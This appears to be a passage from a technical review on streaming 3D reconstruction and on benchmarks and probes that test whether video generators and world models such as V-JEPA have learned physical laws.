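VGGT, an offline reconstruction model, relates every frame to every other frame and must reprocess the whole sequence when a new one arrives. In *Streaming Visual Geometry Transformer*, Zhuo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) changed it so that each frame uses only itself and earlier frames. Their model, StreamVGGT, stores its internal results for past frames and reuses them. They trained it to imitate VGGT, which received all the frames, so StreamVGGT had to estimate from the current and earlier frames what VGGT computed from the whole sequence.

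Liu and colleagues tested both models in the same experiments as Point4Cast. The table shows the errors in reconstructing observed frames, where lower is better.

| Error | VGGT (offline) | StreamVGGT (streaming) | Point4Cast (streaming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, PointOdyssey | 0.464 | 0.525 | 0.428 |
| Camera movement, PointOdyssey | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Points, TAPVid-3D | 0.757 | 0.817 | 0.711 |
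| Camera movement, TAPVid-3D | 0.029 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

Without later frames, the errors in point positions are 8% to 13% higher, and the error in camera movement nearly doubles on PointOdyssey. Imperfect imitation may account for part of the difference. Point4Cast, which started from VGGT's weights, matched VGGT on camera movement on PointOdyssey and did better on the other three measures, so additional training on moving scenes can outweigh the lack of later frames. Its training data included PointOdyssey but not TAPVid-3D. It can revise its estimate of an earlier moment after later frames arrive, which is a form of smoothing.

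Speed is the main reason to accept the loss. A newer streaming model, described in *Linear-Time Online Visual Geometry Transformer with Hybrid Architecture* (2026), takes 27 ms per frame on average and is about 12 times as fast as StreamVGGT.

Point trackers show a similar split. In *CoTracker3*, Karaev (2025) released offline and online versions of the same tracker. *Track-On2* (2025) describes other offline trackers that researchers retrained so that each frame draws only on earlier ones. The loss in accuracy need not be large. Among the trackers that Lu and colleagues list for the DAVIS videos, the online tracker Track-On scores highest, at 65.0 out of 100, ahead of CoTracker3 at 64.5.

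These scores measure the positions of visible points and the detection of hidden ones, but not the positions of hidden points, where later frames should help most. An offline tracker can work out a ball's path behind a box from where the ball comes out, while an online tracker has to forecast it. Lu and colleagues covered the middle of their test videos with a black square and compared a version trained only to track with one also trained to forecast. Training to forecast raised the share of hidden points placed correctly from 68.8% to 82.2% on Physics101 and from 42.6% to 56.9% on driving videos. On the DAVIS videos, which differ from the training data, the share fell slightly, from 61.2% to 60.7%.

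### How later frames help a forecaster

When a model makes a real forecast, the later frames do not exist yet. They can still help in training and in planning.

Other frames are most commonly used as training targets. Point4Cast learned from the pointmaps of moments after its last input frame, and FR3D learned from the features that CUT3R computed with access to the next frame. Developers have to keep the targets from leaking into the inputs. The generator in *PhysStream* (2026) produces all frames of a video together, so every frame can influence every other one. A map of where an object is in each frame would reveal its future path, so the developers withhold these maps in the first training stage. When a user changes an object's velocity in the middle of a video, the program marks the change at the object's position in the first frame, even if the object has since moved.

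Later frames also improve labels, because the offline trackers and reconstruction models that produce them can use frames from before and after each moment to fill gaps and remove jitter. Soraki and colleagues, for example, picked the frames that showed an object most clearly and tracked the object forwards and backwards from there. Smoothed labels work well for the future motion that a model has to predict, but using them as its input history is risky. If the clearest view comes after the forecast starts, the input poses were tracked backwards from future frames. A robot using the model would have only poses from a streaming tracker, so its forecasts could be worse than the test results.

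In planning, a later frame can serve as a goal: the user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the planner looks for actions that lead to it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a still image cannot specify the speed of arrival. A cup that stops at the marked place looks the same at that moment as one that slides through it at 1 m/s, so a planner that only compares images rates both equally. Their model predicts a motion code, computed from the differences between frames, along with the positions. In simple simulated tasks that required stopping at the goal, it reduced the final distance from the goal by 55% for a pendulum and 64% for a cart with a pole, compared with a model that used single frames. It did not improve planning on the robot benchmark PushT.

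Some generators, such as *STRIKE* (2026), first predict images of a few later states and then generate the whole video from them. Unlike smoothing with an observed later frame, this adds no information about the scene. In the ball example, a forecast from one frame has an error of 2 m after one second. Interpolating between the first frame and that forecast gives an error of 1 m at half a second, the same as a direct forecast. Working backwards from predicted states may still make the task easier for a network to learn.

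## Measurements of physics in generated video

The lamp study tested video generators after training them on a few physical systems. Most people use generators as their developers release them, and many benchmarks now measure how well these general models follow the laws of physics. Researchers usually give the generator a first image, often with a text prompt, and check whether the video that follows is physically right. This method needs only the model's output, so it works on commercial products, whereas tests of surprise need a model's prediction errors.

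Researchers check the physics in generated video in three ways. They can compare the video with a recording of what really happened, but this lowers the score of a different outcome that is just as physically possible. They can ask a person or an AI model to judge the video. A judge can accept any plausible outcome but may not notice that a ball falls 20% too slowly. They can also track the objects and test whether, for example, the distance fallen grows with the square of time. This gives a number and needs no recording, but each measurement tests only one relationship.

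### Comparison with filmed experiments

Motamed, Culp and colleagues introduced Physics-IQ, an early benchmark based on real recordings, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (January 2025). They filmed 66 scenarios involving solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets, each twice from three angles, which gave 396 videos of 8 seconds each. In one scenario, a row of dominoes topples towards a rubber duck standing in the middle of the row. Generators that accept only one image received the frame at the 3-second mark, and those that accept video received up to 3 seconds of it. Most also received a description of the scene. All had to generate the remaining 5 seconds.

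The score depends mainly on *motion masks*, which mark the pixels whose brightness changes from frame to frame. The program measures how far the masks of the real and the generated video overlap:

|M_real ∩ M_gen| / |M_real ∪ M_gen|.

The measure is 1 if the masks coincide and 0 if they share no pixels. One version ignores time, so a ball that takes the right path too slowly can still score well. A stricter version compares the masks frame by frame, and another accounts for how long each place stays in motion. The final score also includes the pixel-by-pixel difference between the videos, and is scaled so that a second take of the same experiment scores 100.

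The best generator, VideoPoet, scored 29.5 with several input frames and 20.3 with one. Lumiere scored 23.0 and 19.0. Some gain was to be expected, but on frame-by-frame overlap, which should benefit most from known velocities, Lumiere did better with one frame (0.173) than with several (0.155). The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well these generators used the extra frames.

Sora had the lowest score, 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. An AI judge asked to pick the generated video from each pair was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, compared with 50% for guessing. Motamed and colleagues concluded that visual realism does not imply an understanding of physics. Sora's score was low partly because it often cut to a new shot, and the masks count a cut as motion.

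These results are now out of date. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest score on the original benchmark was 62.6 by mid-2026. The audit, on which two of the benchmark's creators advised, also found that the benchmark partly measured things other than physics.

Of the 198 videos that serve as correct answers, 69 had unclear prompts. In one scenario, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, but the prompt did not indicate its speed, and in HunyuanVideo's version the ball stopped. In the new prompt, the ball hits the duck. Fifty-nine videos, including 20 of those with unclear prompts, contained movement unrelated to the experiment, such as that of the tool that released a falling object, and the masks included it as movement the generator should have predicted. Rädsch and colleagues froze those parts of the picture. They also replaced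 the single score for the whole dataset with one for each video, so that every scenario counts equally.

| Generator | Original benchmark | Corrected benchmark | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 | 1 to 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 32.9 | 34.8 | 2 to 1 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 | 3 to 2 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 | 4 to 6 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 | 5 to 4 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 | 6 to 5 |

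The new formula alone did not change the ranking. Better prompts helped every generator except Wan 2.2, and Sora 2 gained most because it moved the camera less. Removing movement unrelated to the experiments lowered every score on the original scale, and Wan's fell furthest, so some of Wan's original lead came from that movement.

The date of a test can matter more than any of these corrections. With the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, soon after its release, which would have put it first in the table. In April 2026 it averaged 12.7 with the same prompts. A hosted generator can evidently change a lot under the same name, so its results may not be repeatable.

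### Comparison with simulated rigid bodies

Motion masks show where something moved in the image but not where the object was in space. *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) gets the true 3D positions from a simulator. Each of its 100 test cases starts from a photorealistic rendered image and shows one of five events: an object falls, bounces, collides with another at the foot of two ramps, rolls into a row of objects, or drops onto a cluster. Eight generators continued the scene from the first frame and a short description. The evaluation program then tracked points on the objects, estimated their depth, and computed their paths in space.

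The main measure is the average 3D position error divided by the distance the moving objects actually travelled from start to end. The lowest averages were 1.98 and 2.02, from two versions of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, and the highest was 2.84, from Cosmos 2.5. All eight generators had their largest errors on free fall, where they did worse than an object that stayed motionless in the air. Such an object would have an error of about 1 at most, because it is never farther from its true position than the length of the drop. Part of this error probably comes from the depth, which the program has to estimate from the generated video.

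Jain and Wu also found that the generators whose frames looked most like the reference tended to have larger 3D errors. Across the eight generators' averages, the correlation between a standard image-similarity score and 3D error was 0.89. Much of this correlation comes from the two Seedance versions, which had both the lowest image similarity and the lowest 3D error. Without them, the correlation among the other six is only about 0.5. The result still shows that image similarity is a poor guide to the accuracy of 3D motion, but it doesn't establish that higher image similarity generally comes with larger 3D error.

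Jain and Wu trained a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 on 5,000 clips of simulated motion, which reduced its 3D error by about a fifth but hardly changed its image similarity. They chose the checkpoint that did best on the test cases, so the true gain may be smaller. They also found that positions and contacts were easy to recover from the network's internal features with a linear readout, but velocities were not. Zhang and colleagues found much the same for a world model that received single frames.

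As with Physics-IQ, each case has a single reference, so a generated video can obey every law and still lose points.

### Judges

A judge can give credit to more than one outcome. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) had 459 people rate 2,000 videos from eight generators on a 1-to-5 scale for each of 13 physical laws. The two best generators, Wan 2.2 and Google's Veo 3.1, both averaged 3.28. An AI judge trained on the ratings came closer to people's scores than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

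Such ratings are limited by people's sense of physics, which is often wrong even about block towers. A developer also can't tell from a rating of 3 whether the ball fell too slowly or in the wrong direction.

### Measurement without a reference

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that measures physical relationships directly, with 40 tasks including pendulums, melting ice and soap bubbles. An image generator produced the first frames, and eight video generators each made four videos per task, 1,280 in all.

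A generated video has no known scale or reliable speed, so Gao and colleagues test ratios in which these unknowns cancel. Suppose a ball is thrown at speed v and angle θ and lands at the height from which it started. Its greatest height H and its range R are

H = v² sin²θ / (2g),  R = 2v² sinθ cosθ / g,

so H/R = tanθ / 4. For a throw at 45°, the ratio is 1/4, whatever the speed, the strength of gravity, the size of a pixel or the frame rate.

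The score for this ratio is 1/(1 + e/0.10), where e is the difference from 1/4, so a measured ratio of 0.30 scores 0.67. A separate measurement checks that the ball keeps its horizontal speed and follows a parabola, which catches a ball that flies in two straight lines with the right height and range. Gravity cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio test can't detect a ball that falls as slowly as it would on the Moon. The test can also penalise physically correct throws at the wrong angle. A throw at 50° instead of 45° has a ratio of 0.298 and loses a third of the points for this measurement.

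Each video's total score is 15% consistency and 85% physical measurements. An AI judge scores consistency by checking that the objects persist and the event is visible. The measurements count only if the consistency score is at least 80 out of 100. The table shows the averages over all 40 tasks and the scores on three of them.

| Generator | All tasks | Communicating vessels | Free fall | 45° throw |
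|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 57.76 | 97.01 | 29.50 | 29.13 |
| MiniMax H3 | 54.89 | 98.16 | 25.84 | 39.01 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.46 | 97.70 | 34.54 | 17.25 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 37.79 | 99.01 | 24.27 | 22.33 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.66 | 93.09 | 22.72 | 10.36 |
| LingBot-Video | 32.25 | 97.40 | 34.41 | 15.43 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.97 | 95.44 | 23.60 | 7.83 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 18.81 | 94.05 | 18.03 | 0.00 |

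In the task with communicating vessels, liquid in a U-shaped tube should settle at the same level in both arms, and every generator scored above 93. In free fall, the average score was 26.61, although every video passed the consistency check. The benchmark tests whether a ball that starts from rest covers distances in the expected ratio of 1 : 3 : 5 in three equal time intervals, and whether its acceleration is steady. The average physics score was 13.88. With a weight of 85%, it contributed 11.8 points, so more than half of the 26.61 came from the consistency term.

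The two tasks use very different error scales, so the gap between their scores doesn't show how much better the generators handle liquids at rest than falling balls, though it may partly reflect a difference between still and moving scenes. For the vessels, the program divides the difference in liquid level by the height of the whole picture, and the score falls to half only when that ratio reaches 1. If the levels differ by a tenth of the picture's height, which anyone would notice, the total is still about 96. Wan's 93.09 would correspond to a difference of almost a fifth, assuming the liquid had come to rest. In free fall, the score falls to half at an error of 0.10.

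Comparing generators on the same task is safer, because the scale is the same. Seedance 2.5 and VBVR-Wan2.2 scored about 96 on reflecting a laser beam in a mirror, while none of the others exceeded 50. In several failures, the reflected beam was missing. Another task shows floating ice with a stone inside. When the ice melts, the water level should drop, because the ice had been supporting the stone's weight. All eight generators got a physics score of zero on this task.

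Gao and colleagues first tested their program on 480 simple animations that obeyed the laws by construction. The average physics score was 97.53, so the program measures clean images well. They then compared its scores with human ratings of generated videos, using 917 pairs of videos from the same task. The program ranked the two videos in the same order as the reference annotator in 51.58% of pairs, compared with 43.40% for an AI judge that rated the videos directly. Two people agreed on 56.60% of pairs.

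Random ordering would score below 50% here because a tie counts as a third possible answer. People using a five-point scale often give two videos the same rating, while a measured score seldom produces an exact tie. The program agrees with people almost as often as people agree with each other, but people don't agree often enough to settle which videos are physically right.

### From the right event to the right ratio

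A low score on a numerical test can have several causes. The ball may not have fallen at all, it may have fallen at the wrong rate, or the scene may simply be harder than others. Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQ2QBench*, separate these cases by asking questions of increasing strictness about the same kinds of scene. For falling balls, the five levels are:

- *L0:* Does a released ball fall?
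- *L1:* In two matching videos, does the ball released from higher up land later?
- *L2:* If two balls in one video are released together, does the lower one land first?
- *L3:* Does the distance one ball falls grow with the square of time?
- *L4:* Do the fall times of two balls have the ratio √(h₁/h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the distances they fall?

AI judges score the first three levels, and the scores for the other two come from measurements. If the law predicts a ratio R* and the video shows R, the score is exp(−|log(R/R*)|), so a ratio twice or half the correct one scores 0.5. The benchmark has 594 inputs and 23 tasks covering six areas, from mechanics to thermal physics.

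Cui and colleagues tested eight generators. The two they class as proprietary, Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3, led the six open-weight models on all three qualitative levels, averaging 3.41 against 2.53 at L0 (scored from 1 to 5), 0.69 against 0.31 at L1, and 0.67 against 0.33 at L2. The same two averaged 0.76 at L3 and 0.67 at L4. A single ratio that scored 0.76 would be about 32% too large or 24% too small.

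The benchmark's clearest finding is the gap between the last two levels. Generators scored lower on relations between objects than within one object in 42 of 48 combinations of generator and area. In oscillation and statics, the area that includes pendulums, MiniMax H3 scored 0.95 within objects and 0.63 between them. A generator can thus keep a pendulum swinging steadily without giving a longer pendulum the right period. The generators in the lamp study did both, but only after training on lamps.

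Cui and colleagues also measured how much of the predicted difference between two objects appeared in the video. They divided the logarithm of the observed ratio by the logarithm of the correct ratio, so a score of 1 is correct and 0 means that both objects behave alike. The median score was 0.330 for Seedance 2.5 and 0.168 for MiniMax H3. A pendulum four times as long as another, for example, should take twice as long to swing. At these medians, it would take only 26% longer in Seedance 2.5 and 12% longer in MiniMax H3.

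Scores for changes across matching videos are less reliable. Optics had the lowest average L1 score, 0.12, because the generators seldom changed the reflected or refracted ray correctly when the incoming ray changed. Electromagnetism and thermal physics tied for the highest average, 0.73, but their published L1 scores are identical for all eight generators, which suggests a copying error.

Ratios cancel an unknown scale only if the scale stays the same throughout the video. If a falling ball moves away from the camera, from a depth of 1.10 m at the first measurement to 1.20 m at the second, a true distance ratio of 4 appears in the image as 4 · 1.10/1.20 = 3.67. Cui and colleagues estimate the change in depth and correct for it. On motion-capture recordings, this reduced the average error in the depth ratio from 12.5% to 4.6%. In the generated videos, the correction changed scores most for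 the balls that moved most in depth.

The correction works only for single balls on straight paths in front of a fixed camera, so measuring the physics of a generated video requires a 3D reconstruction, which introduces errors. Jain and Wu describe other benchmarks that isolate one concept at a time and estimate quantities such as friction or viscosity from the video.

### What the prompt gives away

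In most of these benchmarks, the prompt describes what will happen, whereas a forecaster given only a single image has to predict what may happen. The prompts in Gao and colleagues' tasks describe how the experiment begins and unfolds, and those in RigidBench state that an object "is dropping". The original Physics-IQ prompts were meant not to reveal the outcome, but some of the corrected ones reveal more, for example that the ball hits the duck.

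Lin and colleagues deliberately add the outcome to PhyGround's prompts. They extended "A ball rolls across a table" to say that the ball reaches the edge and falls off, because otherwise the ball might stop and leave raters no fall to assess. This makes sense for testing whether a generator can show a fall correctly, but it removes the uncertainty that a forecaster would have to express. These tests examine videos drawn from p(X | I, text) rather than p(X | I), and the text rules out most of the alternatives. A high score wouldn't show that the generator can tell a stable cup from an unstable one.

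The choice of generators also limits the conclusions. Gao and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both tested Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3, but neither group tested Veo, Kling, Sora or Grok Imagine. RigidBench includes Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Grok Imagine, but it covers only rigid bodies and uses an older version of Seedance. The top score of 57.76 is therefore the best among eight chosen models, and another generator might do better.

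### Fifty videos of the same coin

None of the tests so far measures a generator's confidence. A video of a coin landing heads is physically correct, but it would look the same whether the generator produces heads half the time or always. Telling these cases apart requires generating many videos from the same image and prompt and counting the outcomes.

Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *PAWBench*, did this with eleven generators. They created 50 scenarios and had each generator make 50 videos of each. In 25 of the scenarios, such as tossing a coin or spinning a wheel, the correct probabilities follow from symmetry or calculation. An AI judge recorded how each video ended. The researchers then compared the shares of the outcomes p with the correct probabilities q by the total variation distance,

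½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|,

where y runs over the possible outcomes, and multiplied the result by 100. A generator that produces 70% heads scores 20, and lower is better.

Cosmos 3 Super had the best average score, 20.5, and Alibaba's HappyHorse had the worst, 43.1. Part of each score is due to chance, since with 50 videos even a perfect generator would average about 6 for a coin and 13 for a six-sided die. But doubling the number of videos hardly changed the scores, so chance does not explain most of the error.

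The averages also exclude scenarios in which fewer than 20 of the 50 videos had a readable outcome. Cosmos 3 Super had five such scenarios and LTX-2.3 had 19, so the generators' averages do not all cover the same scenarios.

In the other 25 scenarios, such as rolling a bowling ball, Pu and colleagues could list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. LTX-2.3 produced the largest share of those outcomes, 72%, but that figure covers only the 18 scenarios where enough of its videos were readable. The generators that produced the widest range of outcomes did not have the most accurate probabilities.

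Pu and colleagues also changed the scenes to test whether the probabilities of the generated outcomes changed correctly. When they tilted a pencil, which changes where it is likely to fall, the generators' outcomes shifted too little or in the wrong direction. When they added text to a Galton board, a board of pins that sends falling balls left or right at random, the outcomes shifted even though the physics had not changed.

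## Tests of whether a model has learned physical laws

Pu and colleagues found that a generator can show a pencil falling and still get the probability of each direction wrong. Whether such a generator understands physics depends on what "understands" means, and researchers use the word for at least six abilities. The table applies each ability to the example of the cup at a table's edge. The last column names a shortcut that would let a model pass the test without having learned a law.

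| Ability | What the model must do with the cup | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible continuation | Produce a video that people accept | Imitate typical videos of cups |
| Surprise | Have a larger error when the cup falls through the floor than when it lands | React to any unusual motion or appearance |
| Extrapolation | Get the fall time right for a table higher than any in training | Rely on a test that lies close to the training data |
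| Intervention | Predict what changes if only the push or the height changes | Recall both versions from training |
| Hidden state | Represent speed, mass or force in a form that other tasks can use | Let the test's own training supply the quantity |
| Open outcomes | Give the right odds that the cup falls | State the average odds for all cups |

The view that video generators are world simulators is based mainly on their ability to produce plausible continuations. OpenAI's 2024 report on its generator Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators*, proposed that scaling up such generators could lead to general simulators of the physical world. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, likewise calls video generation a direct pathway to world models. But its definition is stricter, requiring a physical world model to simulate dynamics according to physical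 laws. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* points out that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the text prompt mentions falling.

Yann LeCun argues for predicting abstract features because much of a video is unpredictable, such as the exact flicker of leaves. An encoder trained together with a predictor can drop those details and keep what is predictable, like objects and their movements. This kind of model produces no video for people to judge, so researchers examine its prediction errors.

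Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, set a stricter test: a model that has learned a law should predict correctly outside the range of its training data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, expect it to apply the law to new tasks. Under Xing and colleagues' strict definition, a world model must predict the result of each possible action, which requires interventions.

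### How surprise is computed

Developmental psychologists show infants a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears, and measure which they look at longer. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applies this *violation-of-expectation* method to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta.

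V-JEPA trains on ordinary videos with large blocks masked out. An encoder f turns the visible part into feature vectors, and a predictor p estimates the feature vectors of the masked part. A second encoder f̄, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's, supplies the correct answers. In the test, the masked part is the future. If c stands for the frames so far and y for the frames that follow, the surprise is

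S = mean | p(f(c)) − f̄(y) |,

averaged over all features. The program moves this window along the clip and averages again. A model passes a pair of clips if S is larger for the impossible one, so guessing scores 50%.

V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark without training on that benchmark. It scored 66% on the GRASP benchmark and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two chatbots that accept video did only marginally better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on every property tested in IntPhys.

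These are best-case figures, because Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that worked best for each model and property. Some clips also differ in low-level ways unrelated to physics, which helped untrained networks average 58% on GRASP's test of whether objects have support. V-JEPA clearly outperformed untrained networks on objects that vanish or change shape, but showed no significant gain on collisions or on solidity, the rule that objects can't pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest this may be because the model's frame rate is limited and such interactions are rare in its training videos.

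### IntPhys 2

A model could score well on paired clips because the impossible clip happens to show the motion that is harder to predict. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) guards against this with sets of four photorealistic clips. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course suddenly or rolls straight on. The change of course is possible only with the brick, and rolling straight on is possible only without it. A model that always has a larger error on the same motion is right in one setting and wrong in the other, so it scores 50%.

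V-JEPA 2, the successor model, scored 57.5% on the main set, and the best chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. People scored 96.4%. The main set has 506 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so V-JEPA 2 did better than chance. But 57.5% was its best result from about a dozen settings. On a held-out set of 172 pairs, it scored 56.4%, only about 1.7 standard errors above chance. The chatbots in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

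### When the lawful event has the larger error

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, applied the same crossed design to a single event, a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting the sphere either stops at the height of the platform, which is physically possible only above the platform, or falls past that height, which is possible only above the opening. They rendered 256 versions of this scene and measured V-JEPA 2's error on the last 36 of 48 frames.

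V-JEPA 2's error was larger when the sphere stopped than when it kept falling, both above the opening and above the platform. It therefore ranked the events correctly above the opening and wrongly above the platform. One likely reason is that continued falling is easier to predict than a sudden stop, whatever lies underneath. A single error threshold, fitted on separate scenes to tell possible clips from impossible ones, was right 53.9% of the time. It flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every clip in which the sphere came to rest on the platform.

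Appearance also changes the error. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents LeWM, the model that Zhang and colleagues tested, which takes an agent's actions as input. LeWM's error rises when an object suddenly jumps to a random place, and the paper presents this as evidence of physical understanding. Hristov and colleagues tested the model on *PushT*, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a block. The error was higher for a block recoloured blue, like the agent, than for an orange one in 233 of 256 episodes, although the simulated positions were the same. Replacing the true action with its opposite also raised the error, so the model does use its action input.

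Scores also depend on where in the video surprise is measured. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches of each video where the violation becomes visible and computed the surprise only for those patches. On pairs that test whether objects move continuously, a model trained on footage from children's head cameras scored about 80% over the whole picture and 54% on the marked patches. Much of its success must therefore have come from parts of the picture where nothing impossible happened. For another model, tested early in its training, the two measurements disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. That model was right on fewer than half of the pairs by either measurement, so the disagreement is weak evidence about models that can do the task.

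Even a perfectly trained V-JEPA would have another problem, because it outputs a single prediction. On the level ridge, a model that predicts the middle has an error of 1 m whether the ball rolls left or right, and zero error if the ball stays balanced, which almost never happens. The error is the distance from the model's prediction, which indicates how improbable an outcome is only if the prediction is the only likely outcome. A model that outputs probabilities could use −log p(y | c) instead, which is the same for left and right and very large for a ball that stays balanced.

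A larger error on an impossible clip shows that the model predicted something else, but it doesn't show that the prediction came from a physical law. A model can predict that falling objects will keep falling without representing a platform.

### Reading physics from a model's internal features

A model may also compute something about physics that doesn't appear in its output. Researchers test for this by training a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a label or a quantity from the model's internal features.

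In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the features of video generators to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones. To get the features, they started from existing clips, ran the generators' steps from noise to video backwards, and recorded the network's features along the way. They trained the probes on 60% of the clips. On the remaining clips from IntPhys and InfLevel, probes on a small version of Wan classified single videos correctly 81% of the time, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2. Probes on the autoencoder's codes, which are the network's input, scored 50%. The signal therefore arises inside the generator, although nobody trained it to judge plausibility.

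The probe learns from labelled examples, so this result shows that the features contain the information, but it doesn't show that the generator uses it to make videos. The signal is also weak on harder clips. Hristov and colleagues trained probes on V-JEPA 2's features for IntPhys 2 and reached 58%, while probes on VideoMAEv2 stayed at chance.

Two studies disagree about how video models represent physical information. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes a probe that reached 70.1% on IntPhys. Removing two or three directions from the feature space brought it close to chance, so the classification of plausibility seems to depend on very few dimensions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) examined V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 and found that an object's direction of motion is represented across many dimensions. Motion direction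 and plausibility also occupy almost separate parts of the feature space. The paper concludes that these networks rely on task-specific heuristics and have no compact, reusable physical state.

Both findings can be correct, because a yes-or-no judgment needs few dimensions even if it is based on a messy mixture of cues. The near-separation of direction and plausibility matters more here, because we would expect a model that applied laws of motion to use an object's direction to judge whether its path is possible.

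### GEOPHYS

The highest scores on IntPhys 2 come from a method without any model of motion. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, used four networks trained only on still images. Each network turns every frame into a feature vector z_t, so a video becomes a path through feature space. With v_t = z_{t+1} − z_t, the path's turning angle at each step is

θ_t = arccos( v_t · v_{t+1} / (‖v_t‖ ‖v_{t+1}‖) ),

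which is zero if the path runs straight. GEOPHYS also measures how much the step length varies, how large the accelerations are, and how badly a linear formula predicts the next vector. For each pair, it labels the video with the less regular path as impossible. With the four networks combined, it was right on 93.3% of IntPhys 2 and on 98.3% of LikePhys, a benchmark of rendered scenes.

Internò and colleagues call the link purely statistical and say they are not arguing that these networks represent physics or reason about it. Their result is a warning about the benchmarks, because if networks that have never processed a video can come close to human accuracy, a high score doesn't require knowledge of laws. It is still unclear what GEOPHYS responds to. The clips come in sets of four, so a score that depended only on the ball's path would be right half the time, and the networks must therefore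 react to the combination of path and surroundings. They may react to a ball overlapping a brick, or to small traces of how the impossible clips were made.

A comparison with recordings of brain activity shows that GEOPHYS does not keep track of hidden objects. When one object goes behind a screen and two come out, one of GEOPHYS's measures rises, as does a brain signal that reflects how many objects people hold in memory. While the objects are hidden, however, the brain signal stays high and GEOPHYS's measure drops to near zero. GEOPHYS compares the features of visible frames, so it has no way to store an object that is out of sight.

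### Moving balls and unfamiliar speeds

Kang and colleagues tested more directly whether video generators learn physical laws. They used a simulator to make two-dimensional videos of coloured balls and trained the generators on them from scratch, so no other footage could influence the result. The videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. Each generator received three frames, enough to determine the balls' speeds, and produced the rest of a 32-frame clip. They then measured the balls' speeds in the generated videos.

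For objects moving at constant speed, a video generator with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average error of 0.012 at speeds and sizes within the training range. This was close to the 0.010 measured on the true videos. Outside the training range, its error was 0.427. More data and larger networks didn't bring the error near the in-range level. A mid-sized network's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

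The networks failed to learn the simple law that the ball shifts by the same amount from each frame to the next. Three experiments suggest what they learned instead.

- *A gap in the speeds.* With training speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, balls with speeds in between tended to drift towards the speeds in the training set. When the researchers narrowed the gap, most of the errors disappeared.
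- *Mirrored videos.* One network trained on balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, and another on the same videos plus their mirror images. Given slower balls, the first made them too fast. The second sometimes turned them round, as if a mirrored video were the closest match.
- *Conflicting features.* After training on balls of one colour and squares of another, a network given a ball in the squares' colour turned it into a square immediately after the input frames. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. Similar tests showed that the networks match by colour first, then size, then speed, and by shape last.

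Kang and colleagues call this case-based generalisation. The same networks were much better at combining familiar events. In scenes with several falling and colliding objects, people judged 67% of videos with new combinations abnormal when the networks had trained on 6 combinations, and 10% when they had trained on 60. For collisions, the networks predicted well at untrained speeds, provided the training speeds surrounded them on all sides.

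### Why the lamps came out differently

The lamp study by Li and colleagues seems to contradict Kang's finding that networks fall back on familiar cases, because three of its six generators produced lamps of unfamiliar length that swung with nearly the right period. Some of the generators also passed an intervention test. In 24 unseen cases, Li and colleagues left the first six seconds of the earthquake's shaking unchanged, then halved, switched or stopped it, which gave 63 altered futures. Wan predicted the resulting change in motion accurately in 60 of them, four other generators in 53 to 63, and SANA in only 27. No training video contained a shaking record edited in this way, so the generators had not been trained on both versions of the same event.

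The most obvious difference is pretraining. Li and colleagues started from generators trained on large collections of general video, while Kang and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. The two networks trained only on lamps are a partial control, since they extrapolated to unfamiliar lengths less often than Wan. But they were also smaller, so size may explain part of the gap.

The lamp test also stays closer to its training data than Kang's test with slow balls. A lamp's period is proportional to the square root of its length, so the shortest test lamp swings with a period only 7% shorter than any in the training set, and the longest with a period 8% longer. In Kang's test, the lowest speed was 60% below the training range. The smaller gap in the lamp test may be why even the lamp networks without pretraining sometimes extrapolated.

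The systems also differ in the range of states each video covers. A swinging lamp passes through every speed from zero to its maximum, all related by the same equation. A ball in uniform motion has only one speed, so a network trained on such videos can predict the motion well by learning a separate rule for each speed.

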